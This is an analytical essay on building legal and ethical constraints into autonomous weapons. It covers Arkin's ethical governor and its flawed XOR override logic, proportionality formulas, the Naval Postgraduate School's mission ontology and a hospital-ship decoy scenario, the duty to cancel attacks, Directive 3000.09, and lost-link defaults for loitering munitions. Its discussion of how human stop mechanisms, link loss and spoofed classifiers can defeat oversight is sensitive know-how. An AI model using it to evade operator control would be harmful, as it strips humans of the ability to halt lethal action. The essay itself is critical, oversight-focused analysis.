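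To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and confirmed that it displayed all the obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether people who use the advisor obey the law more often, which the team left for later experiments.

### Forbidding and permitting an attack

Once the mission is under way, an operator can overrule the governor, either to block a shot or to permit one. Arkin compares the negative override to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot". A single operator can use it immediately from the console, without reading or explaining anything first.

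The positive override permits an attack that the governor has blocked, and it is much harder to use. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, have to approve it by sending separate messages in the correct order. The operator has to read why each violated constraint applies and tick each one off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. In general, Arkin and colleagues do not recommend using it at all, and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely".

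On an armed drone, stopping an attack should be easier than permitting one the governor has forbidden. If an operator wrongly stops a drone from bombing a convoy, that drone or another weapon can usually attack it later, but nobody can undo an attack that two people wrongly permit. The argument is weaker for missile defence, where holding fire can be just as irreversible. It is also weaker when the governor wrongly forbids an attack and soldiers are in danger, for example because an old map marks an enemy mortar position as a hospital. Soldiers may then die while the operator waits five minutes for a superior to answer the radio.

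According to Arkin and colleagues, a system without the positive override "can only err on the side of not firing". That is true of errors the operators might add, but the governor could still permit an attack by mistake if its map lacked a hospital or its perception software mistook a farmer for a soldier.

The published logic for the overrides has a more serious problem. The governor sets a variable called Permission-To-Fire, and the override reverses whatever it finds there:

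| Governor's setting | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Hold fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

Programmers call this an exclusive OR. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack and the operator presses the red button, so the weapon cannot fire. A second later an ambulance pulls up, and the governor switches its setting to "hold fire". If the override is still on, the weapon can now fire, even though the operator and the governor have both ruled out an attack.

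A working system could include an extra check to prevent this, such as cancelling the override whenever the governor's setting changes. It would be simpler to keep the two overrides separate:

may fire = (the governor permits it OR two people permit it) AND nobody has ordered a stop

Under this rule, a stop order works whatever the governor does, but only until the weapon leaves the drone, because Permission-To-Fire has no effect on a missile in flight. The red button is therefore equivalent to the air-defence order ABORT rather than HOLD FIRE.

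The second oddity in the cultural prohibition also affects overrides. Suppose the governor blocks an attack because the robot cannot identify the target, and two officers who think they recognise it want to override. The advisor should warn them about any prohibitions they would violate. But the cultural prohibition evaluates to false for an unidentified target, so the officers might not be warned that the target is standing in a cemetery.

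Arkin and his students also built an abort condition based on the results of the robot's earlier strikes. After each strike, the robot compares the harm it caused with the harm it predicted, and unexpected harm raises a score called guilt. As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and at a set maximum it loses them all until after the mission. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might be able to override these restrictions as well, if they accept responsibility and an outside review.

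In one simulation, a drone drops a bomb that is expected to cause no civilian harm, but it kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The score rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25), or about 58 out of a maximum of 100. The 2 is for the deaths themselves, and the 50 and 25 are penalties for exceeding the casualties and damage that the target's importance allowed. Each death within the allowance adds only 0.75, so more than 130 civilians could die within it before the robot lost all its weapons. The team chose the weights arbitrarily, and anyone using the score in a real weapon would have to choose them again with great care.

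### The inputs to the governor

The simulator gave the governor the correct identities of the soldiers and the cemetery. A real robot would have to identify them from its sensor data. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate identification will eventually be possible, but acknowledge that in most situations it is beyond the state of the art. They expect robots to become better at it than people because robots can carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine reports from many viewpoints.

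Even a good classifier can give the governor mostly false targets when real ones are rare. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 10 are combatants. Its software recognises 95 percent of combatants and mistakes 5 percent of civilians for combatants. It will label about 60 people as combatants, and about 50 of them will be civilians. A certainty score that accounted for how rare combatants are would reflect this, but the governor only compares a score calculated elsewhere with a threshold.

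The robot holds fire if it has no evidence that it is obliged to fire, but a prohibition does not stop it if it has no evidence that the prohibition applies, for example because nobody entered the cemetery in the database. This is default negation again, as with the bus at the railway crossing. A safer version would hold fire unless it had positive evidence, such as a recent survey of the area, that there was no protected site nearby.

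Fighter aircraft carry a similar safeguard called a runtime monitor, a simple program that takes over from the pilot to avoid crashing into the ground. It uses inputs such as height and speed, which instruments measure directly. But the governor's inputs must include whether a person has surrendered, which is as difficult to encode as hostile intent.

### "Vaporware" and other objections

Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists working prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the guilt score, with videos of each. The prototypes ran in a simulator with invented data, and the perception software they would need did not exist. In the debate covered by the Chronicle of Higher Education's *Robots at War* (2012), the governor was called "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. That description is too harsh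 about the program itself, but it is fair if the governor is judged as a weapon.

Arkin called the work a proof of concept. He told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use it: "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback." The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later returned to the subject with a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to develop benchmarks for how well autonomous weapons follow ethical standards. Measuring this is a more modest aim than building a weapon that follows those standards, and it should come first. The New Republic reported that ASIMOV had a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, with contracts going to weapons makers such as RTX and Lockheed Martin.

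Some critics think no amount of engineering would be enough. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, calls the governor a fantasy because combat changes too quickly for any fixed set of rules. He quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who describes the laws of war and rules of engagement as "a hodge-podge of laws, rules, heuristics, and principles". Asaro thinks their main purpose is to make people consider the ethics of what they are doing, and that they cannot make a machine do this. Fleischman also cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a complete formal system of morality would need a "God's eye view" of every relevant fact.

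Arkin argues that a robot does not need to work out what is right, because people have already done that in the laws of war. The robot only has to apply them. He also thinks many of these laws are explicit enough to encode in fairly simple logic. This works for a ban on bombing a marked hospital, but much less well for proportionality, where the law requires a judgement and the governor uses a table of invented levels.

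Fleischman's argument from computer science is weaker. Englert and colleagues devised a situation in which one of two choices is clearly better, but identifying it would require solving the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. No algorithm can solve this for every program, but people can't either, and a governor that doesn't reach an answer in time can hold fire.

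The philosopher Robert Sparrow also objected that someone must be responsible for a war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous robot did. Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, made a related argument about machines that learn, whose operators can no longer predict what they will do. Matthias later wrote a paper on whether an ethical governor is philosophically sound, and firmly rejected the idea. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), he said that the use of autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

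Arkin and colleagues reply to Sparrow that the advisor makes responsibility explicit, though they accept that expecting it to solve every problem would be naive. They reply to Matthias that the governor's rules are readable and do not change through learning during a mission. This is a good answer for the rules, but engineers today would almost certainly use a trained neural network to identify targets, and the operator could not predict its mistakes by reading the rules. The gap that worried Matthias would then be in the perception software, which the governor relies on.

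Fleischman's broadest complaint is that the governor is an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes killer robots respectable and wars easier to start. Arkin's own survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public lends some support to this, as 69 percent of respondents thought robots would make it easier to start wars. A governor can check individual attacks but not a government's decision to go to war. In the same survey, 59 percent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, so most respondents would presumably not want a positive override that was easy to use.

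### Proportionality as a formula

In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, tried to replace tables like Arkin's with formulas. They started from the targeting cycle, the sequence in which commanders set goals, analyse targets, choose weapons, attack and assess the result. They then placed each legal test at the stage where commanders normally apply it. Their formulas use two quantities, incidental harm to civilians and military advantage:

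- Proportionality: an attack is legal if harm ÷ advantage is no greater than a threshold p.
- Minimisation of harm: choose the option with the lowest harm ÷ advantage.
- Choice of target: if two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians less.

The minimisation rule would improve on Arkin's procedure in the convoy case. If the Hellfires harmed no civilians, their ratio would be zero, so the rule would select them over the bomb even though they were less likely to destroy the convoy.

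But the attack with the lowest ratio does not always cause the least harm. Suppose one attack would kill two civilians for an advantage of 4, and another would kill four civilians for an advantage of 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the rule selects the attack that kills twice as many people. The formula works best when the options offer about the same advantage, such as different ways of hitting the same target.

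The formula for choosing a target also has a gap. As printed, it selects target x if x and y offer similar advantages and x endangers civilians less, and otherwise it selects target y. Suppose x offers a far greater advantage than y and endangers civilians less. Because the advantages are not similar, the formula selects y, which is worse in both respects. The law that the formula encodes applies only when the advantages are similar, so the programmer would need a separate rule for other cases.

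Obtaining the numbers is the harder problem. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders don't put figures on harm or advantage. They propose that people rate many possible outcomes of attacks, and that a program learn from these ratings to score new ones. The legal tests would remain readable rules, while trained networks could supply the estimates. This makes it easier to see which test an attack passed or failed, but the formula would use a mistaken estimate of harm without correcting it. The law also gives no value for p, so somebody would have to choose it, much as Arkin's team chose its levels of acceptable damage.

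The framework is hypothetical, and Kwik and colleagues left its verification to future work. They think distinguishing combatants from civilians may remain very difficult for software, but they expect that it will soon be able to distinguish military from civilian aircraft.

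## Mission orders checked before launch at the Naval Postgraduate School

Arkin's ethical governor checks each attack when the robot proposes it. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Sanders wrote his ten rules, developed a way to check the orders for a whole mission before launch. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue that people can supervise a vehicle ethically without constant communication by adding constraints to its orders, such as no-fly zones, time limits and permissions it must obtain first.

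The work grew out of robot submarines. The school tested the first, Phoenix, at sea in the mid-1990s. A separate computer on board ran a logic program that took the place of a submarine's commander and reasoned through the mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that this worked well, but the team realised that in general nobody could prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. Their next submarine, Aries, followed a fixed set of steps instead, and they could prove a mission correct by checking every possible outcome. Neither submarine had ethical constraints in its software. The team began working on those in the early 2010s, with larger and more powerful robots in mind.

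### Three exits from each goal

A mission in this method is a set of goals, such as "search for the sailor" or "return to the ship", each linked to the goals that may follow it. This is a finite state machine, a system that, like a traffic light, is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules.

The vehicle can leave a goal by three exits:

- **Succeed:** it has done what the goal required.
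- **Fail:** it cannot achieve the goal and has no prospect of doing so. An engine that doesn't start at the first attempt is not yet a failure, because the vehicle can keep trying.
- **Constraint:** it recognises that carrying on would break a rule. The 2020 report calls this exit "exception".

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, separate the constraint exit from the failure exit because the two often call for different next goals. For example, a drone searching for a lifeboat might have orders not to enter a neighbouring country's airspace. If its camera breaks, it should go home so another drone can take over. If its search pattern is about to take it over the border, it still works, so it could search the rest of the area or ask permission to cross. With a single exit, the planner would have to give both cases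 the same next goal, which would mean either sending a working drone home or keeping one with a broken camera searching.

Planners can leave some exits blank, and *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) gives the defaults. A goal with no fail exit uses its succeed exit. A goal with no constraint exit uses a mission-wide default, such as halting to await orders, or its own fail exit if the mission has none.

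The default response to a failed goal is often harmless on a rescue mission, where a drone that cannot mark the lifeboat with a beacon should still stay nearby, but it is riskier on an armed mission. In a mission to protect a merchant ship from pirates, one early goal is to confirm the mission's authorities. A build log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows that this goal had no fail exit, so a drone that failed to confirm them would still go on to identify the boats. Later goals in that mission do call for human approval before any attack.

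The defaults can also combine badly. If a mission has no default for constraints and a goal has only a succeed exit, the vehicle moves on to the same next goal whether it succeeds, fails or detects that it is about to violate a constraint.

Because the set of goals is fixed, a computer can try every route through it. If a mission has at most ten goals in a row, each with three possible outcomes, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of outcomes. Loops remove this limit because the vehicle could repeat them forever, so the researchers at first restricted them and later allowed them if a time limit ends the loop. A test log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows 1,363 paths through a lifeboat mission, of which 49 contain infinite loops. In one of them, the drone fails to find the lifeboat, goes back to the search area and starts again. A rescuer would want this, provided that low fuel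 or a time limit eventually sends the drone home.

### The command language and the ontology

Planners write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format with a fixed set of goal types such as Search, Patrol, Rendezvous and Attack. The terms are close to those sailors already use. Software can translate the file into several programming languages, so different robots can follow the same orders. Under the 2020 report's approach, an officer should read the orders and confirm that they understand and approve them. If the officer can't, the orders probably need rewriting.

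This is meant to avoid the problem in Arkin's design where the operator reads one version of a rule and the robot runs another. But each AVCL goal still has a title and a description for people, separate from the links that determine what the vehicle does next, so an officer who reads only the titles could miss a wrong link.

The file then goes through two kinds of check. One looks for format errors, such as a missing field or a number outside its permitted range. The other checks meaning using the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal description of terms and their relations from which software can draw conclusions. The terms include missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. The relations include which goal comes next if one fails, and which constraints apply to a goal.

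Two relations matter most for the proof. In the 2022 paper, *canExecute* means that a vehicle can complete a particular goal, and *canIdentify* means that it can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. (The build log lists a similar relation to *canExecute* under the name *canMeet*.) With these, the check can prove that:

- the vehicles can perform the mission's goals;
- they can recognise the constraints that apply;
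- no path through the mission has a vehicle ignoring a constraint;
- at least one path could achieve the mission.

The last proof is useful because a drone that never takes off satisfies every constraint on attacking. The other proofs can catch ordinary planning mistakes. For example, if the orders tell a drone to broadcast a warning but its ontology entry lists no way to do so, the planner finds out before launch rather than during a pirate attack on a merchant ship.

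The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes the aim as giving commanders confidence that their systems "will not do what they are forbidden to do". The proof justifies that confidence only if the mission file contains the right constraints and the vehicle detects when they apply.

### The hospital ship

The 2020 report, which the weapons maker Raytheon funded, applies the method to four simulated scenarios. In the first, drones help recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, and in the second they help track a lifeboat. The third is the mission against pirates. In the fourth, an enemy tries to make the drones attack a friendly hospital ship.

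The enemy's team secretly boards the ship in harbour and attaches devices that can imitate a warship's electromagnetic signals. The team withdraws to a safe distance, switches the devices on and watches. A swarm of armed drones protecting the harbour has orders to respond to threatening signals above a set strength.

In the immediate-reaction version, the relevant part of the graph is a straight line:

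receive threat signals → move to the threat → attack

The drones attack the hospital ship. The report calls this a war crime, though such a mistake would usually be one only if the people responsible had acted recklessly or worse.

The other version adds identification and a human decision. The table combines the order of goals in Brutzman and McGhee's diagram with the exits listed in the mission file.

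| Goal | Succeed | Fail | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive threat signals | Move to the threat | Same, by default | Return for recovery |
| Move to the threat | Identify the ship | Same, by default | Return for recovery |
| Identify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | Ask the commander | Ask the commander | Return for recovery |
| Ask the commander to confirm the counterattack | Attack | Fall back and regroup | Return for recovery |
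| Fall back and regroup | Search for intruders | Same, by default | Return for recovery |

The commander refuses, so the drones spare the hospital ship and look for the people who planted the devices. The decision goes to the commander even if the drones cannot identify the ship.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that ethical control leads to better warfighting. The scenario supports this for a false alarm, where an immediate response would sink a friendly ship and let the real attackers escape. But the scenario doesn't include a genuine attack, in which the defenders could lose ships while waiting for the commander. The report mentions the bombing of the USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000, when attackers came alongside in a small boat packed with explosives. It says the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. A fair comparison would run both versions against both a false alarm and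 a genuine attack, and record how long confirmation takes.

### A missing link in the published mission

The mission file that Brutzman (2020) published as *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml* is supposed to encode the version with human confirmation. One of its links differs from the diagram:

- Diagram: move to the threat → identify the ship → ask the commander → attack or fall back
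- File: move to the threat → attack

No other goal in the file leads to the identification step, so the drones never reach four of the ten goals: identification, the question to the commander, the order to fall back and the search for intruders. They attack the hospital ship just as they do in the immediate-reaction version. Someone probably adapted the file from that version, where the same link is correct.

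The file was an example for simulation, so the mistake endangered nobody. But checks before launch should catch this kind of mistake, and the logged checks did not report it. The build log correctly shows no format error for the file, because the link points to a goal that exists. The log also lists a software tool version from September 2021, so the link was still there at least a year and a half after the file's last listed change.

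The log does contain a warning about this goal, but for a different reason. "Move to the threat" has no fail exit, so the software made failure lead to the same next goal as success, which in the file is the attack. A swarm that could not reach the threat would go straight to its attack goal. So would one whose receiver had broken down, because the goal of receiving threat signals has no fail exit either. The warning was one of 39 about missing fail exits that the software produced when it converted the example missions, and most of the others were about harmless steps such as sending a periodic report.

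The exhaustive test reported "93 paths tested; no infinite loops" for both versions. A working checkpoint would have added goals and a fork, and therefore more paths, so the matching numbers suggested that the checkpoint wasn't working. But the test checked for infinite loops, and a mission that goes straight to an attack has none. The test program has a separate option to warn users about dangerously under-specified missions.

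The simplest repair is to correct the link. A search for goals that no other goal leads to would also find this mistake in future missions. A stronger repair is to make the commander's approval a constraint on the attack. In the file, approval is only an earlier goal, so a wrong link can bypass it and let the attack proceed without approval. Brutzman and colleagues say that constraints can force a vehicle to consult a commander before using lethal force. The ontology check could then test that rule on every path to the attack.

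The file also has a mistake in its operating area. A comment gives the longitude as 121°53′37″ west, which matches Monterey, where the school is, but the software reads 121.506, with no minus sign. By the usual convention, a positive longitude is east, which would put the harbour defence in the Yellow Sea off China. A check that longitude lies between −180 and 180 would accept this value.

### Conditions outside the model

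Even a correct graph is incomplete. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not specify when a goal may begin, what counts as success or failure, or which signs show that a vehicle is about to break a constraint. Developers and commanders have to describe these separately, in text and diagrams.

The goal titled "Confirm In-Port Counterattack?" lists the task "Contact operational commander", so a programmer could reasonably count it as a success once the commander answers. If the answer were "no", the drones would still take the succeed exit and attack. The graph is the same whether success means "the commander replied" or "the commander said yes", so a proof about the graph cannot show which meaning the programmer chose.

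The file also sets no time limit for the commander's reply, although it limits the search for intruders to 6,000 seconds. A programmer would have to decide how long armed drones should wait beside a ship that might be hostile.

The hospital-ship mission also has no goal in which the drone checks for new guidance once the attack starts. The pirate mission includes one, with a note that people watching the attack may interrupt or override it. In the hospital-ship mission, a stop order could still work through the constraint exit, but only if someone had made "no stop order received" a constraint on the attack.

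The 2020 report lists several other conditions that should end a task, including a time limit, low power, equipment damage, danger to friendly forces and an overriding human order. It recommends future work to express these conditions precisely in AVCL, so planners in 2020 could not yet rely on the language to do this.

### Unintended conclusions from the ontology

The Mission Execution Ontology uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose designers assumed that any set of facts may be incomplete. OWL therefore treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, unlike the default negation in Sanders's Policy 10.

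OWL software treats missing information as unknown rather than false, which makes it awkward for checking orders. If the ontology requires every attack goal to have an approving officer and the planner forgets to name one, a person checking the form would send it back. OWL software can instead infer that an unnamed approving officer exists and report no contradiction. Brutzman and colleagues describe this general problem, in which rules intended to limit what a mission contains sometimes add things to it.

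OWL also allows one thing to have two names. If a rule permits only one next goal after success and the planner lists both "search for intruders" and "attack", the software may infer that these are the same goal. The planner can prevent this by stating that the two goals are different, but must remember to do so for every pair that could cause trouble.

In 2022 the team was exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data have the required form. SHACL could treat the missing officer as an error, as a commander would expect from a check before launch.

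### A valid proof from a false classification

The most important limit would remain even with a perfect ontology. The 2022 paper assumes that the vehicle can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. A simplified proof for the hospital ship might go like this:

1. Whenever the drone recognises a hospital ship, it takes the constraint exit and does not attack.
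2. The drone always recognises a hospital ship.
3. Therefore, the drone never attacks a hospital ship.

When the enemy switches on the decoys, the drone's software classifies the hospital ship as a warship. Because the software has not identified a hospital ship, the drone attacks instead of taking the constraint exit. The proof's conclusion still follows from its premises, but the second premise was false.

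The relation *canIdentify* makes this easy to overlook because it is either true or false and doesn't record how often the vehicle is right. If a classifier recognises 99 percent of hospital ships, someone has to decide whether that counts as "can identify". If they decide it does, the proof treats the classifier as perfect. An enemy trying to deceive the classifier would push the error rate above 1 percent.

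Brutzman and colleagues accept machine learning for classifying contacts from noisy sensor data but consider it unsuitable for following rules of engagement. The readable rules, and any proof about them, would then depend on a trained classifier, as with Arkin's governor.

Human confirmation helps if the commander has information besides the drone's classification. An officer in the harbour may know exactly where the hospital ship is moored, and will be suspicious if the drone reports a warship there. An officer far away who sees only the classification has much less reason to refuse.

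### Qualification tests

The 2020 report proposes qualifying robots for missions as the Navy qualifies sailors, with a card of tests for each type. Some tests would provoke the robot to see whether it breaks its constraints. The results would apply only to the hardware and software versions tested.

Such tests could provide evidence for *canIdentify*, but many would be needed. A classifier that misidentifies 1 percent of hospital ships would have about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing them would also provide little evidence of how the classifier would handle a kind of decoy that the testers had not thought of.

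Phoenix and Aries had shown that the control software could run a submarine at sea, but without the ethical constraints. For the constrained missions, the 2020 report relied on simulation. It recommended field experiments and noted that the team still had to demonstrate the full method, including the ontology check, for all four scenarios. Brutzman's project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, also describes tests and simulations leading up to field experiments. In October 2022 Brutzman made the rescue mission in *SailorOverboard.xml* a template for a course on networked unmanned systems. It is a good first mission for students because mistaking a floating log for a sailor would only waste some fuel.

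## The legal duty to cancel an attack, and weapons that cannot be reached

The drones in the hospital-ship mission had no orders to check for new guidance once they began an attack. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to keep checking. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

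An engineer could write the article as an abort condition:

cancel or suspend if it is apparent that (the target is not a military objective OR it has special protection OR the expected civilian harm is excessive)

Arkin's governor showed how hard the conditions in brackets are to test. The word "apparent" adds another difficulty, because a fact has to be apparent to somebody. A bomber pilot who sees children run onto a bridge has to break off the attack, but if a munition with no video link films the same children, no human knows they are there.

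### Who has to notice

One answer is to limit the duty to people who can act on it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. This sensibly excuses a clerk at headquarters who hears about a strike but cannot call the pilot. But it would also excuse a crew that launches an autonomous munition with no radio receiver, so an army could escape the duty by leaving out the receiver.

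The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, avoids this result by asking what people should have done before launch. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper since edited and reissued, cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution alone. Designers therefore have to let the user monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose of its launch.

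The ICRC does not accept such a mechanism as a complete defence. If the commander could have used a weapon that let a human step in before the strike, the rules on precautions may require its use. On this view, the facts must become apparent to a person, and an army that launches a weapon nobody can watch or reach must justify that choice in advance.

The user must also judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to civilian use. A munition that could lawfully have hit the bus at noon might hit it an hour later, when it is full of commuters. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The duty to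 cancel would then arise less often, because these objects stay military. It could still arise if, for example, a tank's crew surrendered or a family took shelter beside it before the strike.

The ICRC's backup feature is underspecified, because no sensor can measure whether a weapon still "serves the military purpose" of its launch. The wording closely follows a 1996 protocol on landmines, which also sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A 1907 treaty requires unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An engineer can build a timer to meet either rule, and a rule for autonomous weapons would need similar figures.

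The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty to cancel part of customary law, which binds every state. Because the ICRC describes this as a duty to do "everything feasible", a government can argue that recalling a weapon without a receiver isn't feasible.

Some lawyers think people can make the necessary judgements before launch. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that people make them when they set the limits within which the weapon may act. Governments have taken related positions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye does not accept that references to human control require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting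 Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records that Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

The law cannot require every weapon to be recallable, as the critics say. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while some munitions search for hours. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) each minute of something happening that would oblige the attacker to cancel. The risk is then 1 percent for a shell in the air for one minute and about 97 percent for a munition that searches for six hours (1 − 0.99³⁶⁰). Judgement before launch can reasonably replace supervision on a short flight, but on a long one it works only where very little changes, such as the deep water where CAPTOR listened for submarines.

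### Directive 3000.09 as a specification

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) sets the American rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it exempts mines, so it wouldn't apply to CAPTOR. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive permits autonomous weapons, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

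The requirement closest to an abort condition concerns time and place. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". As a rule for a programmer:

- if the weapon can finish within the time, area and other limits, continue;
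- otherwise, end the engagement, or ask the operator before going on.

Unlike Sanders's ten policies, the directive includes a default for when the conditions fail. But it refers to intentions, and the weapon can test only numbers. Suppose a commander wants to stop a convoy before it reaches a town. The staff estimate that it will arrive at 14:30, so the programmer enters 14:30 as the time limit. If the convoy arrives at 14:10, an attack at 14:20 meets the time limit but takes place among houses. Adding the town's boundary as a second limit would prevent this, but only if someone foresaw the problem.

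The choice between ending the attack and asking the operator is also incomplete. A weapon that asks needs a time limit for the answer and instructions for what to do meanwhile. A munition ten seconds from impact can wait only if it can turn away first. The directive doesn't define what ending an engagement means for a weapon already in the air, which could fly on and search for another target, crash in a field, or self-destruct.

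The directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It mentions "communications degradation" only in the glossary, as one cause of failure alongside jamming and software errors. Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

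A weapon that loses its link inside its permitted time and area may therefore continue if reviewers accept the risk, but the directive leaves the designer to decide whether it should. If the weapon is about to exceed either limit, it has to end the engagement because it can no longer get instructions from the operator.

The directive requires the interface to give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", but it doesn't specify that deactivation must work after launch. A system that let its crew shut down the launcher, but not a munition they had already fired, might well satisfy this wording.

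The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, set a stronger requirement by calling for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle does not cover a munition that uses no AI. Arguably, it also does not cover one that is behaving as its designers intended in a situation that has changed.

The directive defines operator-supervised weapons as those that let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Such weapons can skip senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The chance to avoid this slow review encourages supervision, but officials can still approve a weapon that nobody can supervise.

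The officials check the time-and-area rule before development but don't have to check it again before fielding. At that stage, they check that the weapon has been tested realistically and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the time-and-area rule itself.

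The January 2023 version still appears to be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The Pentagon may reorganise before it updates them. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

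### Calling off a munition in flight

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals and attacks the source without contacting anyone. Israel's later Harop has a camera and a data link, so an operator can break off the dive and return the aircraft to circling. The American Switchblade has a similar feature, which its manufacturer calls a "wave-off".

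In air-defence terms, a wave-off is closer to HOLD FIRE than to ABORT, because it works on a weapon already in flight. It is also the most direct way to carry out the duty in Article 57(2)(b). A Switchblade operator who sees a child beside the target can turn the munition away, but a Harpy crew can't do the same, even if someone phones to report that a family is sheltering beside the radar.

But a wave-off needs a working link, and the link is often weakest near the target. Vehicles carry jammers, which become more effective as the drone approaches. Hills and buildings can also block the radio signal as the drone descends. In Ukraine, manufacturers have responded with software that tracks a target the pilot has marked on the video and flies the drone the last few hundred metres to it, even if jamming cuts the link.

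Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the target. That description fits the start of the attack, but the pilot can't cancel it during the last stretch. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for a truck's crew to climb out with their hands up while the pilot looks at a blank screen. The software wouldn't respond to their surrender, because it is tracking the shape of the truck, which hasn't changed.

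Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot can normally see the video feed and turn the drone away until impact. When there is jamming, a cable therefore serves the duty to cancel much better than software that continues the attack without the pilot. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag on a tree and break, so the drone still needs a default action for when it loses contact with the pilot.

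### Five defaults for a lost link

Designers usually choose among five responses to link loss. Each can be right, and each can also go badly wrong.

| Default | Reason to choose it | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | An enemy can't protect a target just by jamming | A ceasefire begins after launch, and the munition attacks anyway |
| Return | It ends the attack and saves the drone | Enemy soldiers follow the drone back and shell the crew |
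| Loiter | The link may recover | The drone circles inside the jammer's range until its battery runs out over a village |
| Land | It avoids an explosion | The drone comes down in a field with a live warhead, and children find it |
| Self-destruct | It leaves no live warhead and nothing to capture | The link fails above a crowded market |

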